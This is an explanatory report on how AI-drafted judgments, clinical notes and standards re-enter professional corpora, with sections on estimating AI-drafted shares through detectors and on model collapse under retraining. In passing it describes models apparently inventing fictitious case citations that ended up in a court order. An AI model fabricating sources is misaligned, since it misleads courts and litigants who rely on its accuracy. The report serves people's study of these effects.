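# AI-drafted court decisions, clinical notes and standards: how they feed back into professional norms

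## How professional records set norms, and how AI drafts enter them

A judge writes a decision to settle a dispute, a doctor writes a clinical note so that the next doctor knows what happened, and a committee writes a technical standard so that one firm's bolts fit another firm's nuts. Long after these texts have served their original purpose, colleagues cite them, count them, copy them and write them into contracts, and in doing so establish what counts as proper work. A professional norm is a rule or standard of good practice that a profession applies and revises, partly through what its members write. A profession's corpus is the body of texts it consults.

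Language models now write the first version of some of these texts. Such a text is called an AI draft, even if a person later edits or signs it. AI drafts enter the same corpus as other texts, and people draw on that corpus to write new documents, with or without a model, which creates a feedback loop. How this loop can affect a norm depends on how texts gain authority, which differs a good deal between courts, hospitals and standards committees.

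### How each kind of text acquires authority

Courts have the most formal system. In common-law countries, such as the United States and England, judges follow precedent, meaning earlier decisions on the same legal question. A precedent binds only the courts below the one that set it, though it may persuade others, so many decisions bind fewer courts than outsiders assume. When Kansas prosecutors relied on a 2007 federal ruling to defend a phone search, the judges replied, in an opinion on the Kansas Courts website, that a single federal trial judge's decision was not binding precedent. But a decision from a high enough court can last for generations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Modes of Constitutional Analysis* describes how the US Supreme Court relied on three early twentieth-century cases, one of them from 1916, to give the word "Legislature" a broader meaning.

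Civil-law countries traditionally give past cases less formal weight, but software can change that. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes China's Same Type Case Reference system, which dates from 2015. The system searches millions of judgments for cases comparable to the judge's own, and accountability rules require the judge to decide consistently with them.

Clinical notes influence professional norms in aggregate, though nobody has to obey any one of them. Coders turn the notes into the diagnosis and procedure codes that insurers pay on, researchers pool them to study which treatments work, and expert witnesses in malpractice cases draw on records like them when they tell a court what competent doctors customarily do. Thousands of notes listing examinations that doctors never performed would distort the picture of ordinary care far more than a single such note.

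A technical standard usually starts out voluntary and becomes binding when a buyer writes it into a contract or a regulator cites it in a rule. A supplier who then departs from it is in breach, so its wording matters as much as a statute's. In many standards "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a drafter who swaps one for the other changes what thousands of firms must do. Clinical guidelines work in a similar way once hospitals and insurers adopt them.

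### Language models, training and retrieval

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. *AI Cannibalism and the Law* (Cyphert, Perl and Tu, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "how are you", which a model is more likely to continue with "doing" than with "cheese". Because the pick is random, the same request can produce different drafts.

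The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token throughout a collection of text, often trillions of tokens long, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen collection, such as one court system's judgments, to suit the model to a particular job. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

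In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the request. The model then writes its answer from those passages, without any change to its weights. This lets a model whose training ended last year use a judgment issued this morning.

Courts already use AI for drafting. Ferrari and colleagues report that in Brazil the Rio de Janeiro State Court has an assistant called ASSIS that drafts decisions from the case file and existing case law, and the Supreme Court has one called MARIA that drafts the summaries at the head of its opinions. In the United States, the start-up Learned Hand sells a tool for judges and says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use it (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). The Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026 that offers selected judges summaries, research and drafting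 help (*Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges*, Daily Journal, 2026). In a survey cited by Minnesota Lawyer, about 22 per cent of judges said they used AI daily or weekly, but this figure covers any use in their duties and doesn't measure how many decisions began as AI drafts. In clinics, software uses audio of the consultation to draft a note for the doctor to sign. Members of a standards committee can draft a clause with any general-purpose chatbot.

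### Five routes back into use

Suppose a trial judge must decide when a tenant may withhold rent over a leaking roof. The statute requires the tenant to give the landlord notice. The judge's drafting tool produces a competent paragraph, except that it says the notice must be *written*. Most of the cases in the model's training data involved letters, which made the extra word likely. This tenant did send a letter, so the word doesn't affect the outcome. The judge signs the decision, and neither side appeals. The paragraph can then spread through training, retrieval, formal authority, copying or imitation.

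Training is the route most people think of. The court publishes the decision, someone adds it to a dataset, and a developer trains a model that assigns "written" a slightly higher probability than before. Open training sets regularly include American judgments. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) includes 40 million pages of decisions from the Caselaw Access Project, a digitised Harvard collection, and 900,000 cases from CourtListener, a free database of court records. *Common Corpus* (2025) draws on the same two sources, with about 13.8 billion tokens from Harvard's collection and 22.6 billion from CourtListener. Its Harvard cases end in 2020, before judges had chatbots, so any AI-drafted judgments must come in through CourtListener, which keeps growing. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text that language models had generated, but AI-drafted judgments will be hard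 to spot because they look like any others and seldom carry a label.

This route is slow. Kandpal and colleagues collected their text in late 2024 and released it in June 2025, and a developer who wanted to use it still had to train a model. Texts can be gathered faster. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data*, from September 2025, lists Federal Court decisions up to 1 August of that year. A fair guess for the time between a judge signing a decision and a model being trained on it is several months to a couple of years. A court system that owns both the judgments and the model could shorten this. Brazil's judiciary keeps a central store of more than 337 million proceedings, which it uses to train models, among other things. Ferrari and colleagues remark of FaXin, the legal model that China's Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, that the "AI-influenced decisions of today become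 tomorrow's training data". Clinical notes mostly stay out of public training sets because they are confidential (the medical text in the Common Pile comes from published articles). They would have to reach a model through a hospital or software vendor that trains on its own records.

Once a database has indexed the paragraph, an AI assistant can retrieve it and put it back into use without any model being trained on it. In *CourtListener Is Now Available Inside Claude*, O'Diah (2026) announced in May that Claude and other assistants could search the CourtListener database directly. Its owner, the non-profit Free Law Project, says it holds over 10 million opinions. O'Diah suggests several requests, including one for a memo on how the federal appeals courts have treated an issue, with the leading cases cited. A lawyer who asks for a similar memo about repairs and rent could get back last week's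 "written notice" with a genuine citation, which makes the word "written" look safer to rely on than it is.

Two experiments suggest that retrieval can amplify AI drafts as well as pass them on. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions with ten real web pages for each and added synthetic articles one at a time. When two thirds of the pages were synthetic, they filled about 80 per cent of the top ten search results. The accuracy of the answers stayed close to its initial 68 per cent, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. However, the model that produced the articles had been told to write like a specialist in search rankings, so the result may not apply to court decisions, which judges do not write to rank well.

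In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had a model answer a question from web pages, turned its answer into an article, put the article among the pages and asked again, repeating this over many rounds. Of 1,528 such simulations, 79.6 per cent ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. In one set of 101 questions comparing products, people or places, 3 per cent had uniform answers at the start. Replacing a single page with one of the model's own articles raised that share to 23 per cent, and replacing every page raised it only to 29 per cent. Without such articles, the answers kept their normal variety.

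The simulations used questions about things like the best video games, and Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm. No new human-written pages arrived during the simulations, whereas courts issue new decisions every day. Convergence is also not a fault in itself, because courts want like cases to get like answers, and the Brazilian labour courts built their own assistant partly for that reason. It is more worrying that when Druck and Smith ran one question nine times, different answers survived each time, because a legal rule that prevailed in this way would be uniform but arbitrary.

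Formal authority takes effect at a different pace. If the judge with the leaking roof sat on an appeals court and the word "written" were part of the ruling, the courts below would have to apply it from the day of the decision, whether or not anyone there had ever used a language model. A trial judge's paragraph can only persuade other courts, and it may go unread for years until a lawyer needs it. Schlegel, in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, argues that a lawyer's misuse of AI usually harms one case while a judge's ruling "becomes law". That is true of appellate rulings but overstated for most others. Clinical notes have no formal authority. A clause in a standard has no force until it is adopted, but then it has a great deal, often for as long as the contract or regulation that cites it stays in place.

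Copying is the fastest route, since it takes seconds and doesn't require a model. A doctor carries yesterday's note forward into today's. A judge reuses a paragraph from the last rent case, and judges in Brazil have a clear incentive to do so because they issue an average of about 8.6 final rulings per working day. Sometimes a court adopts text written by one side's lawyer. *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* recounts a Georgia divorce in which the judge's order relied on two fictitious cases, possibly invented by a model. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, a common practice in overburdened courts, and an appeals court threw it out. Invented cases are easy to catch because anyone who looks them up will find that they don't exist. The Justice Speakers Institute warns that small inaccuracies in AI summaries can also slip into orders and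 opinions, and checking every citation would not catch a superfluous adjective before "notice".

AI drafts also influence norms through people who learn the profession from these texts. A new law clerk reads recent decisions before drafting one, and a junior doctor learns from the notes on the ward what a respectable examination includes. If the decisions say "written notice", the clerk will accept that as the rule and keep believing it, even in offices where nobody uses AI. Imitation takes years, roughly as long as a cohort takes to move from training to seniority. It is also the hardest route to trace, because people restate the rules they have absorbed in their own words, leaving no matching phrase to search for. Institutions can add pressure by giving judges good reason to learn what an AI system tends to recommend. According to Ferrari and colleagues, FaXin sends an alert for supervisory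 review whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and the record counts in the judge's performance review.

Of the five routes, only training can cause model collapse, the loss of rare content and growing error in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The uniform answers in Druck and Smith's simulations resemble model collapse, but the model's weights never changed, and it would have given varied answers again if it had been shown the original pages. A developer who kept every AI draft out of the training data would prevent those drafts from causing model collapse, but they could still change norms substantially through retrieval, authority, copying and imitation.

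### Stall, distortion or no effect

For anyone who looks after a corpus, the question is whether the loop stalls a particular norm, distorts it or leaves it alone. A norm stalls when it changes more slowly than the judgment of the people who apply it, or stops changing. This would happen if judges gradually came to think a text message to the landlord should be enough, but AI drafts kept requiring a letter. Cyphert and colleagues feared stalling in particular. They argued that lawyers who write their appeals with a model trained on existing law may put forward fewer new arguments, and courts would then have fewer occasions to change course.

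Distortion is a different failure, in which a norm ends up somewhere practitioners' own judgment would not have taken it. The word "written" becomes a requirement that no legislature passed and no judge argued for. That requirement may persist. Alternatively, the next judge may hear the case of a tenant who only telephoned, check the statute, find no such requirement and strike the word out, in which case the loop has not changed the norm.

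Counting how often the phrase appears cannot distinguish between these, because lawyers and doctors copied from one another long before language models, and true and false statements of the law spread by the same routes. That requires a comparison with what practitioners would have settled on without the drafts, which nobody can observe directly.

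## Estimating how much of a corpus was drafted by AI

Nobody can observe how a norm would have developed without AI drafts, but it is possible to estimate what share of a corpus AI drafted. If AI drafted 1 per cent of a court's recent judgments, those judgments are unlikely to have changed how the whole court writes about rent, unless one of them came from an appeals court. At 40 per cent, it is reasonable to suspect that they did. A corpus's maintainers can survey its authors, count disclosures, read the logs of drafting software, run a detector on each document, or estimate the AI share of the whole collection statistically, without classifying individual documents.

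### Surveys, disclosures and logs

Surveys are inexpensive, but they count the people who use AI rather than the documents it drafted. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at a firm for the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. A student who once asked a chatbot to explain a term counts the same in that figure as one who had it write every memo. Surveys are still useful because they show which tools people use, and therefore which tools' output a detector needs to recognise.

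Disclosures are at least tied to particular documents. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas recently began requiring lawyers to disclose generative AI in their filings. Koebler (2026), in *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*, describes a voter fraud case there in which the defence stated that an AI tool had helped with "portions of this brief", without saying which. Counting such statements also misses people who use AI without disclosing it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found that non-disclosure was common in political campaigns, where people also have reasons not to mention AI.

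Logs are the best evidence where they exist. If drafting software stores both its first version and the version that the judge or doctor signed, comparing the two shows how many documents began as AI drafts and how much of each draft survived. A hospital that supplies one note-writing tool could get a nearly complete count this way. But a court's system has no record of a judge pasting a paragraph from a personal chatbot account. For documents that outsiders wrote, or that predate the logs, estimates have to rely on the text alone.

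### How a detector scores one document

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is by running it through a language model and recording the probability the model assigns to each token. A model mostly picks probable tokens when it writes, so its prose tends to score as more predictable than a person's. For other detectors, a developer collects human and AI texts on similar subjects and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Both methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a document is flagged. A lower threshold catches more AI drafts but also flags more documents written entirely by people.

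AI drafting is hard to detect in legal prose because a clause that lawyers have repeated for fifty years is highly predictable no matter who typed it. In *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, an account of a November 2026 study by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and RegLab, the researchers explain that law has a narrower vocabulary than general speech and a lot of boilerplate, which leaves a detector less signal. They add that the developers of commercial detectors may not have trained them on legal writing. Pangram, which sells a leading detector, says in *AI detection for legal professionals* that it tunes its product to avoid false alarms from boilerplate, statutory language and citations. A court would want to test the company's claim on its own judgments.

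Quotations cause a different error. A judgment may quote statutes and earlier cases at length, and those passages are human writing even if a model drafted everything around them. The prosecutors in the Texas case put the defence's filings through Pangram and got mixed results. They argued that most of the text Pangram had not flagged consisted of quotations from evidence, court records and case law. Anyone scoring a corpus of judgments should remove the quotations first.

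### Correcting the count for detector error

A raw count of flagged documents is wrong in two ways. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written documents that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI drafts that it flags. The flagged share of a collection therefore has two parts:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

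true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 18 per cent of a court's judgments, and tests have shown a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, the estimated true share is (18 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 19 per cent. The two figures are close because the false alarms and the missed drafts nearly cancel out. If the detector instead flags 3 per cent of judgments and its false-positive rate is also 3 per cent, the estimate is zero, however good the detector is at catching AI drafts. It would be expected to flag that many judgments even if no judge had used AI.

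The correction can estimate the share of AI drafts in a collection, but it cannot identify which flagged judgments are false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 judgments, or 2 per cent, are AI drafts. The detector with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate flags 18 of them, along with about 10 of the 980 judgments written by people. About a third of the 28 flagged judgments are therefore human-written. Applying the formula to the flagged share of 2.8 per cent gives the correct figure of 2 per cent, because it removes the expected number of false alarms from the total.

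A flag's reliability also depends on how common AI drafting is. With the same detector, fewer than one flag in twenty falls on a human-written judgment in the collection where the true share is 19 per cent. An accusation is weakest where AI use is rare, which is probably also where it would do most damage to a reputation. *SurfacePrint* (2026), which presents a lightweight detector based on typography and had funding from a Canadian project on synthetic content in courts, warns that a flag should never be the sole evidence in a high-stakes decision. In the Texas case the prosecutors had more than a flag, since the defence had already disclosed its use of AI. The judge rebuked the defence lawyers for using AI to produce arguments he called "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless", and a detector score could not have shown that the arguments lacked merit.

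The formula becomes unreliable when a detector flags human and machine text at similar rates, because it then divides by a number near zero. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested popular free detectors on Kazakh, a language for which few tools exist. One detector flagged 81.4 per cent of human-written passages and scored human text as more machine-like than machine text. At stricter thresholds, no detector caught more than 1.3 per cent of the machine-written passages, while four flagged between 1.6 and 2.5 per cent of the human ones. No correction can extract an AI share from numbers like those. Legal English is closer to ordinary English than Kazakh is, but a court should still measure both rates on its own texts before it relies on the formula.

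### Estimating a share without classifying documents

The AI-drafted share can also be estimated without flagging documents. Suppose the word "underscores" appears in 2 per cent of the sentences people write, 10 per cent of the sentences a model writes, and 4 per cent of the sentences in this year's judgments. If nothing else has changed, a quarter of the sentences in the judgments came from the model, because a mixture of three parts human text to one part AI text would contain the word at that rate. The calculation is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2), the same formula as before with a word in place of a flag.

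A single word is unreliable evidence, so the full method uses the frequencies of many words. Researchers take a reference set of human texts and a reference set of AI texts and work out how probable a given sentence is under each, P for the human set and Q for the AI set. If a is the AI share of the mixed collection, the sentence's probability there is (1 − a)P + aQ. The researchers multiply these probabilities across all the sentences and find the value of a that makes the product largest, which is called the maximum-likelihood estimate. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes the method's first well-known use, in 2024, on scientists' reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences. Models had substantially modified an estimated 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of the text of those reviews soon after ChatGPT appeared.

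That figure is a share of text, not of documents, so a tenth could mean one review in ten written wholly by a model or a few AI sentences in every review. The difference matters for a corpus of judgments because a model may have written the background of a judgment but not the legal rule. The same paper describes a study that used several detectors on more than 40,000 news articles, in which AI text was more common in introductions than in conclusions. Sampling only the first page of each judgment could therefore badly inflate the estimate.

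The method assumes that human vocabulary hasn't changed since the reference set was written, which is a strong assumption in law. If a legislature passes a statute that makes courts discuss "proportionality", the word will become more common in judgments whether or not any judge uses a chatbot. Researchers can reduce the problem by excluding subject-specific words and comparing cases of the same type. They also have to assume that the AI reference texts resemble the output of the tools people actually use. Texts generated with a general chatbot may be a poor guide to the output of a system that a court has fine-tuned on its own judgments.

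### Federal complaints, 2019 to 2026

The clearest series so far for American courts comes from Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. They studied the rise in pro se litigants, people who sue without a lawyer, whose share of federal civil cases (excluding those brought by prisoners) rose from a long-standing 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. To check whether AI contributed to this rise, they sampled 200 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, for each year from 2019 to 2026. They drew each one from the CourtListener archive by picking a random day and then a random civil case from that day. They removed the header stamped by the court's filing system and ran the remaining text through Pangram. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram gave a probability above zero that its contents were AI-generated.

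Of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, Pangram flagged one. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023, 3.5 per cent from 2024, 10.5 per cent from 2025 and 18 per cent from early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the 2023 figure represents only two documents, which could both be mistakes, while the 2026 figure represents 36. Given sampling error alone, the 2026 share could be between about 13 and 24 per cent, so the rise is clear but its exact size is uncertain.

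The 800 older complaints, the best feature of the design, give a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent on real legal documents, boilerplate included. For the detection rate, Shah and Levy relied on an earlier evaluation in which Pangram missed between 0.5 and 3.8 per cent of AI texts. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors make errors of both kinds. They become less accurate when AI text has been paraphrased or mixed with human writing, and researchers have found that they disproportionately flag the work of people writing in a second language. The older complaints largely resolve the concern about false positives, at least for the kinds of people who filed them, but they can't be used to estimate how many AI drafts Pangram misses. If Pangram catches 96 per cent of AI-drafted complaints, the corrected share for 2026 is about 19 per cent,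 but if it catches only half, the share is about 36 per cent.

The sample biases the estimate in the same direction. CourtListener gets these documents from users of a browser extension called RECAP. They are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers, and they upload relatively few pro se cases. Shah and Levy therefore regard their figures as a lower bound if people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do. That seems right for complaints containing AI text but is less certain for complaints drafted by AI, because a complaint could also be flagged if a lawyer wrote it and had a chatbot polish two paragraphs.

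### Complaints in the Bay Area

Shah and Levy suggested extending their work to state courts, which handle the great majority of American lawsuits. The Stanford researchers collected complaints from four state courts, and their paper, *Detection Objection*, shows how badly a detector can mislead there. When they ran the detector at different settings on the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, it flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of them. The correction formula could in principle reconcile such results, but only with error rates measured at each setting on the same kind of document.

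To measure those rates, the researchers needed filings that AI had certainly helped to write. Hardly any filing comes with proof of that, so they used filings with fake citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which judges have caught parties citing nonexistent cases, and by Hicks's account it now holds more than 2,000. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), the Stanford team combined nearly 1,000 filings of this kind with control documents to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. A second tool, ScoreMix, calibrates a detector's scores and estimates what share of new filings looks more like the filings with fake citations than like those from before ChatGPT.

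On this measure, AI-assisted complaints in Santa Clara rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of those examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that both exclude debt collection cases. Focal News reports that the share among Santa Clara complaints from people without lawyers rose from 19 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent in 2026. The share among lawyers' complaints there was about a third.

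The lawyers' figure is surprising because Pangram flagged only 18 per cent of Shah and Levy's federal sample, which also consisted largely of lawyers' complaints. Lawyers in Silicon Valley may use AI more than lawyers elsewhere, or Pangram, which was not calibrated on legal text, may have missed many AI-drafted federal documents that the Stanford method would have caught. The two studies used different courts, samples and definitions, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

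Stanford's method is trained on filings with fake citations, which come from people who didn't check their work. Hicks says that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. The method could therefore miss a careful lawyer's edited AI draft, which may look more like a complaint from 2019 than like these filings. This is presumably part of why Stanford HAI calls the estimates conservative. The method might also mistake amateur legal writing for AI. The controls are meant to prevent that, and how well they do so matters most for the 72 per cent.

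Neither study measured judgments, so a court cannot use these figures to estimate how much of its own output was drafted by AI. The figures also don't measure quality. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who did not work on the study, told Focal News that AI drafting "doesn't imply anything about quality".

### Calibrating with old texts and known drafts

A corpus that reaches back before 2022 contains thousands of documents that were almost certainly written without a chatbot's help. For this reason, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of software for spotting invented citations, took its source briefs only from January 2012 to December 2021. A court can set a detector's threshold by running it over old judgments and raising the threshold until the detector flags, say, one in a hundred.

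The old texts should match the new ones in case type and format. Older judgments often survive as scans that software has converted into text. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of AI-written mathematics, notes that such conversion can insert symbols typical of AI writing into human documents. A threshold set on those documents would be too high, so the detector would miss AI drafts among cleaner modern files.

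The people writing the documents may have changed too. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million federal filings, found nearly the same rise in pro se cases as Shah and Levy, so a detection threshold based on old complaints reflects a different mix of writers. Over time, clerks who learn their trade from AI-drafted judgments may also start to write like them without using AI. The false-positive rate would then rise, and measured AI use would grow even if actual use did not. A court could check for this by asking a few judges each year to write some decisions without AI and running the detector on them.

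Old texts can't be used to measure the detection rate. In the Kazakh study, the researchers set detectors' thresholds on human text. Some of these detectors kept their false-positive rate close to 1 per cent on new human writing but still missed much of the machine text. A court needs drafts of known origin to measure detection. It can take the case files behind some old judgments, have its drafting tool write new decisions from them, and ask judges to edit the results as they normally would.

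Any estimate has to account for editing. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 per cent. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, argues that better detectors cannot fully solve the problem, because quite different ways of working with a model can produce identical wording. If a judge rewrites every sentence of an AI draft, the decision is still AI-drafted in the sense that matters for norms. The superfluous "written" in the paragraph about a tenant's notice could easily remain after the rewriting had removed every stylistic trace of the model. Conversely, a judge who writes a decision alone and asks a chatbot to smooth the prose may get a high AI-detection score for a text whose legal content is entirely human. Only logs or an honest account from the author can distinguish these cases.

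These estimates go out of date as new models appear. *SnapJudge* found that Pangram 4, working from extracted text, caught 32.4 per cent of AI-written mathematical proofs. If a detector did as badly on federal complaints, Shah and Levy's 18 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 55 per cent. There is no evidence that detectors do this badly on complaints, but the estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which few courts have measured. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* cites work by Jaeho Lee at the research group Epoch AI showing that detectors sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors. A model fine-tuned on a court's judgments produces this kind of text. The Stanford researchers expect detection to get harder for the same reason.

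A court that wants to track AI drafting over time should retest its detector on drafts of known origin whenever its judges switch to a new model, and rescore a sample of decisions from earlier years whenever the detector changes. Without those tests, a fall in the share of decisions flagged could mean either that judges had returned to writing their own or that the newest model's prose was more like theirs.

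## Predicting what happens when models are retrained on AI drafts

A court that has estimated how many of its judgments AI drafted can begin to predict what would happen to a model trained on them. Published predictions differ because they make different assumptions about what data each new model learns from and define "collapse" differently. Some researchers have proved that making 1 per cent of the training data synthetic is enough to cause model collapse, and others that models can avoid collapse even when almost all of the data is synthetic.

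### How rare wordings disappear

In this research, a generation is one round of training a model and having it write training texts for the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces model collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations, the main one being error from finite sampling.

Suppose 1 per cent of a court's judgments on leaking roofs accept a text message as notice to the landlord, and a model has learned that frequency exactly. The model writes 100 new judgments. Each has a 0.99 chance of leaving out the text-message rule, so the chance that all 100 leave it out is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If they all do, a successor trained only on those judgments would have no example of the rule, and neither would any model after it. A rule found in half of the judgments is practically certain to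 appear in at least one of the 100. The text-message rule is also practically certain to survive if the model writes 1,000 judgments, because the chance of losing it falls to about 1 in 23,000.

If the rule survives the first generation, its share changes at random, perhaps from 2 per cent to 1 and then to 0, where it stays. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this simplified process one wording eventually replaces all the others, and that each wording's chance of taking over equals its original share. The text-message rule therefore has a 99 per cent chance of dying out and a 1 per cent chance of becoming the only rule. They call the loss of rare content early collapse and the convergence on a narrow range of output late collapse.

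The fewer times a wording occurs in the original data, the sooner it is likely to disappear. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that the chance of an item surviving k generations is at least 1 − e^(−λ/k), where λ is the number of times it occurs in the original data. Over 100 generations, that minimum is almost 100 per cent for a wording with 1,000 occurrences and just under 10 per cent for one with 10.

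The other two kinds of error come from imperfect fitting, and more data alone does not remove either. One arises when the model is too simple for its data. If damages for a leaking roof cluster around £500 and £5,000, a single bell curve fitted to them predicts many awards in the middle that no judge has made. The other arises when the training procedure produces a poor fit even though the model could have represented a better one.

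Variety also shrinks when a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. In each generation, 100 numbers are drawn from the current distribution and a new normal distribution is fitted to them. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small, on average by a factor of 99/100. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent of the original. Most runs end with less than that, with a median of about 13 per cent, because a few runs with unusually large variances pull up the average. Dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run.

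The loss can take a very long time. A court that retrained its model every year would take a century to reach 100 generations, and with 10,000 numbers per generation the same loss would take about 10,000 generations. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that variance rarely shrinks fast enough to matter in practice, but they found faster damage in image generators. When they trained each generator only on its predecessor's images, the generators went from making new images to copying their training images within several rounds. This happened sooner with smaller training sets, so an institution with a small corpus may be at greater risk.

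Unlike these toy examples, language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so no wording becomes strictly impossible. But drafting tools often favour the most probable tokens, so a wording with a probability of 1 per cent may never appear. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that when a tool does this, even a model that matched its training text perfectly would overproduce common phrases.

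Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations, and fine-tuned the next generation of the model on those. Later generations wrote more of the text that the first model rated as highly probable, along with some strange text that it rated as almost impossible. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, the later models got only slightly worse.

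### Replacement and accumulation

The outcome depends a good deal on what happens to the old texts. Developers can train each generation only on new synthetic text (replacement) or add synthetic text to everything they already have (accumulation). In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues also tested adding new real data in every round, and enough of it slowed or stopped collapse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the difference between replacement and accumulation for linear regression. Imagine a court that predicts damages from facts about each case, such as the size of the leak and the length of the delay, by giving each fact a weight. It fits the weights to real awards, uses them to produce synthetic awards with some random noise added, and then fits new weights to those. Let T be the number of cases in each generation, d the number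 of facts per case and σ² the variance of the noise. The first model's expected error, measured as the squared distance from correct predictions, is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount again, so the error in generation n is n × E₁. Under accumulation it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow, because each new batch of noise joins a growing pool of data. The tenth batch, for example, makes up a tenth of the data, so it shifts the weights a tenth as far as it would alone and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

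Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a developer who discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each time to match the size of the accumulated pool. In that case, the error grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first generation's error.

| Generation | Replacement | Growing amounts of synthetic data only (approximate) | Accumulation |
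|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A large dataset is therefore a poor substitute for the originals. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) reaches a similar result for bell curves. When each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the variance collapses unless the datasets grow fast enough.

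Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories. Under replacement, prediction error rose at every size, and by the eighth generation a 125-million-parameter model was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. The error under replacement rose faster when the researchers made the models favour probable tokens more strongly.

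With their image models, the error still rose slowly when they accumulated pictures of faces. The generated faces kept broad features such as gender but lost glasses and accessories. A legal model with the same fault would keep the main rules on repairs and lose the exceptions.

Synthetic data can still do harm even when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data alongside real data can produce a worse model than training on the real data alone. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulation cannot make models better from one generation to the next.

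### Errors that more data cannot remove

In that regression, all the errors are random, so they partly cancel out. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied synthetic data that is wrong in a consistent way, like the output of a drafting tool that always puts "written" before "notice". They trained a model once on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. In the simplest version, with plenty of data, its error is approximately

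σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not. A model fitted to the mixture is a fraction p of the way from the real pattern to the synthetic one, and squaring that distance gives p²c².

"Strong Model Collapse" describes a point beyond which adding data at the same synthetic share no longer improves the model. Its abstract correctly says that 1 per cent synthetic data can be enough to cause this. But if the drafts share an error of size c, the squared error that remains at 1 per cent is one ten-thousandth of c², which may be too small for anyone to notice. At 10 per cent it is a hundredth of c², and at 40 per cent it is 16 per cent of c². To judge the danger, a court has to know the synthetic share, how wrong the drafts are,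 and whether they are all wrong in the same direction.

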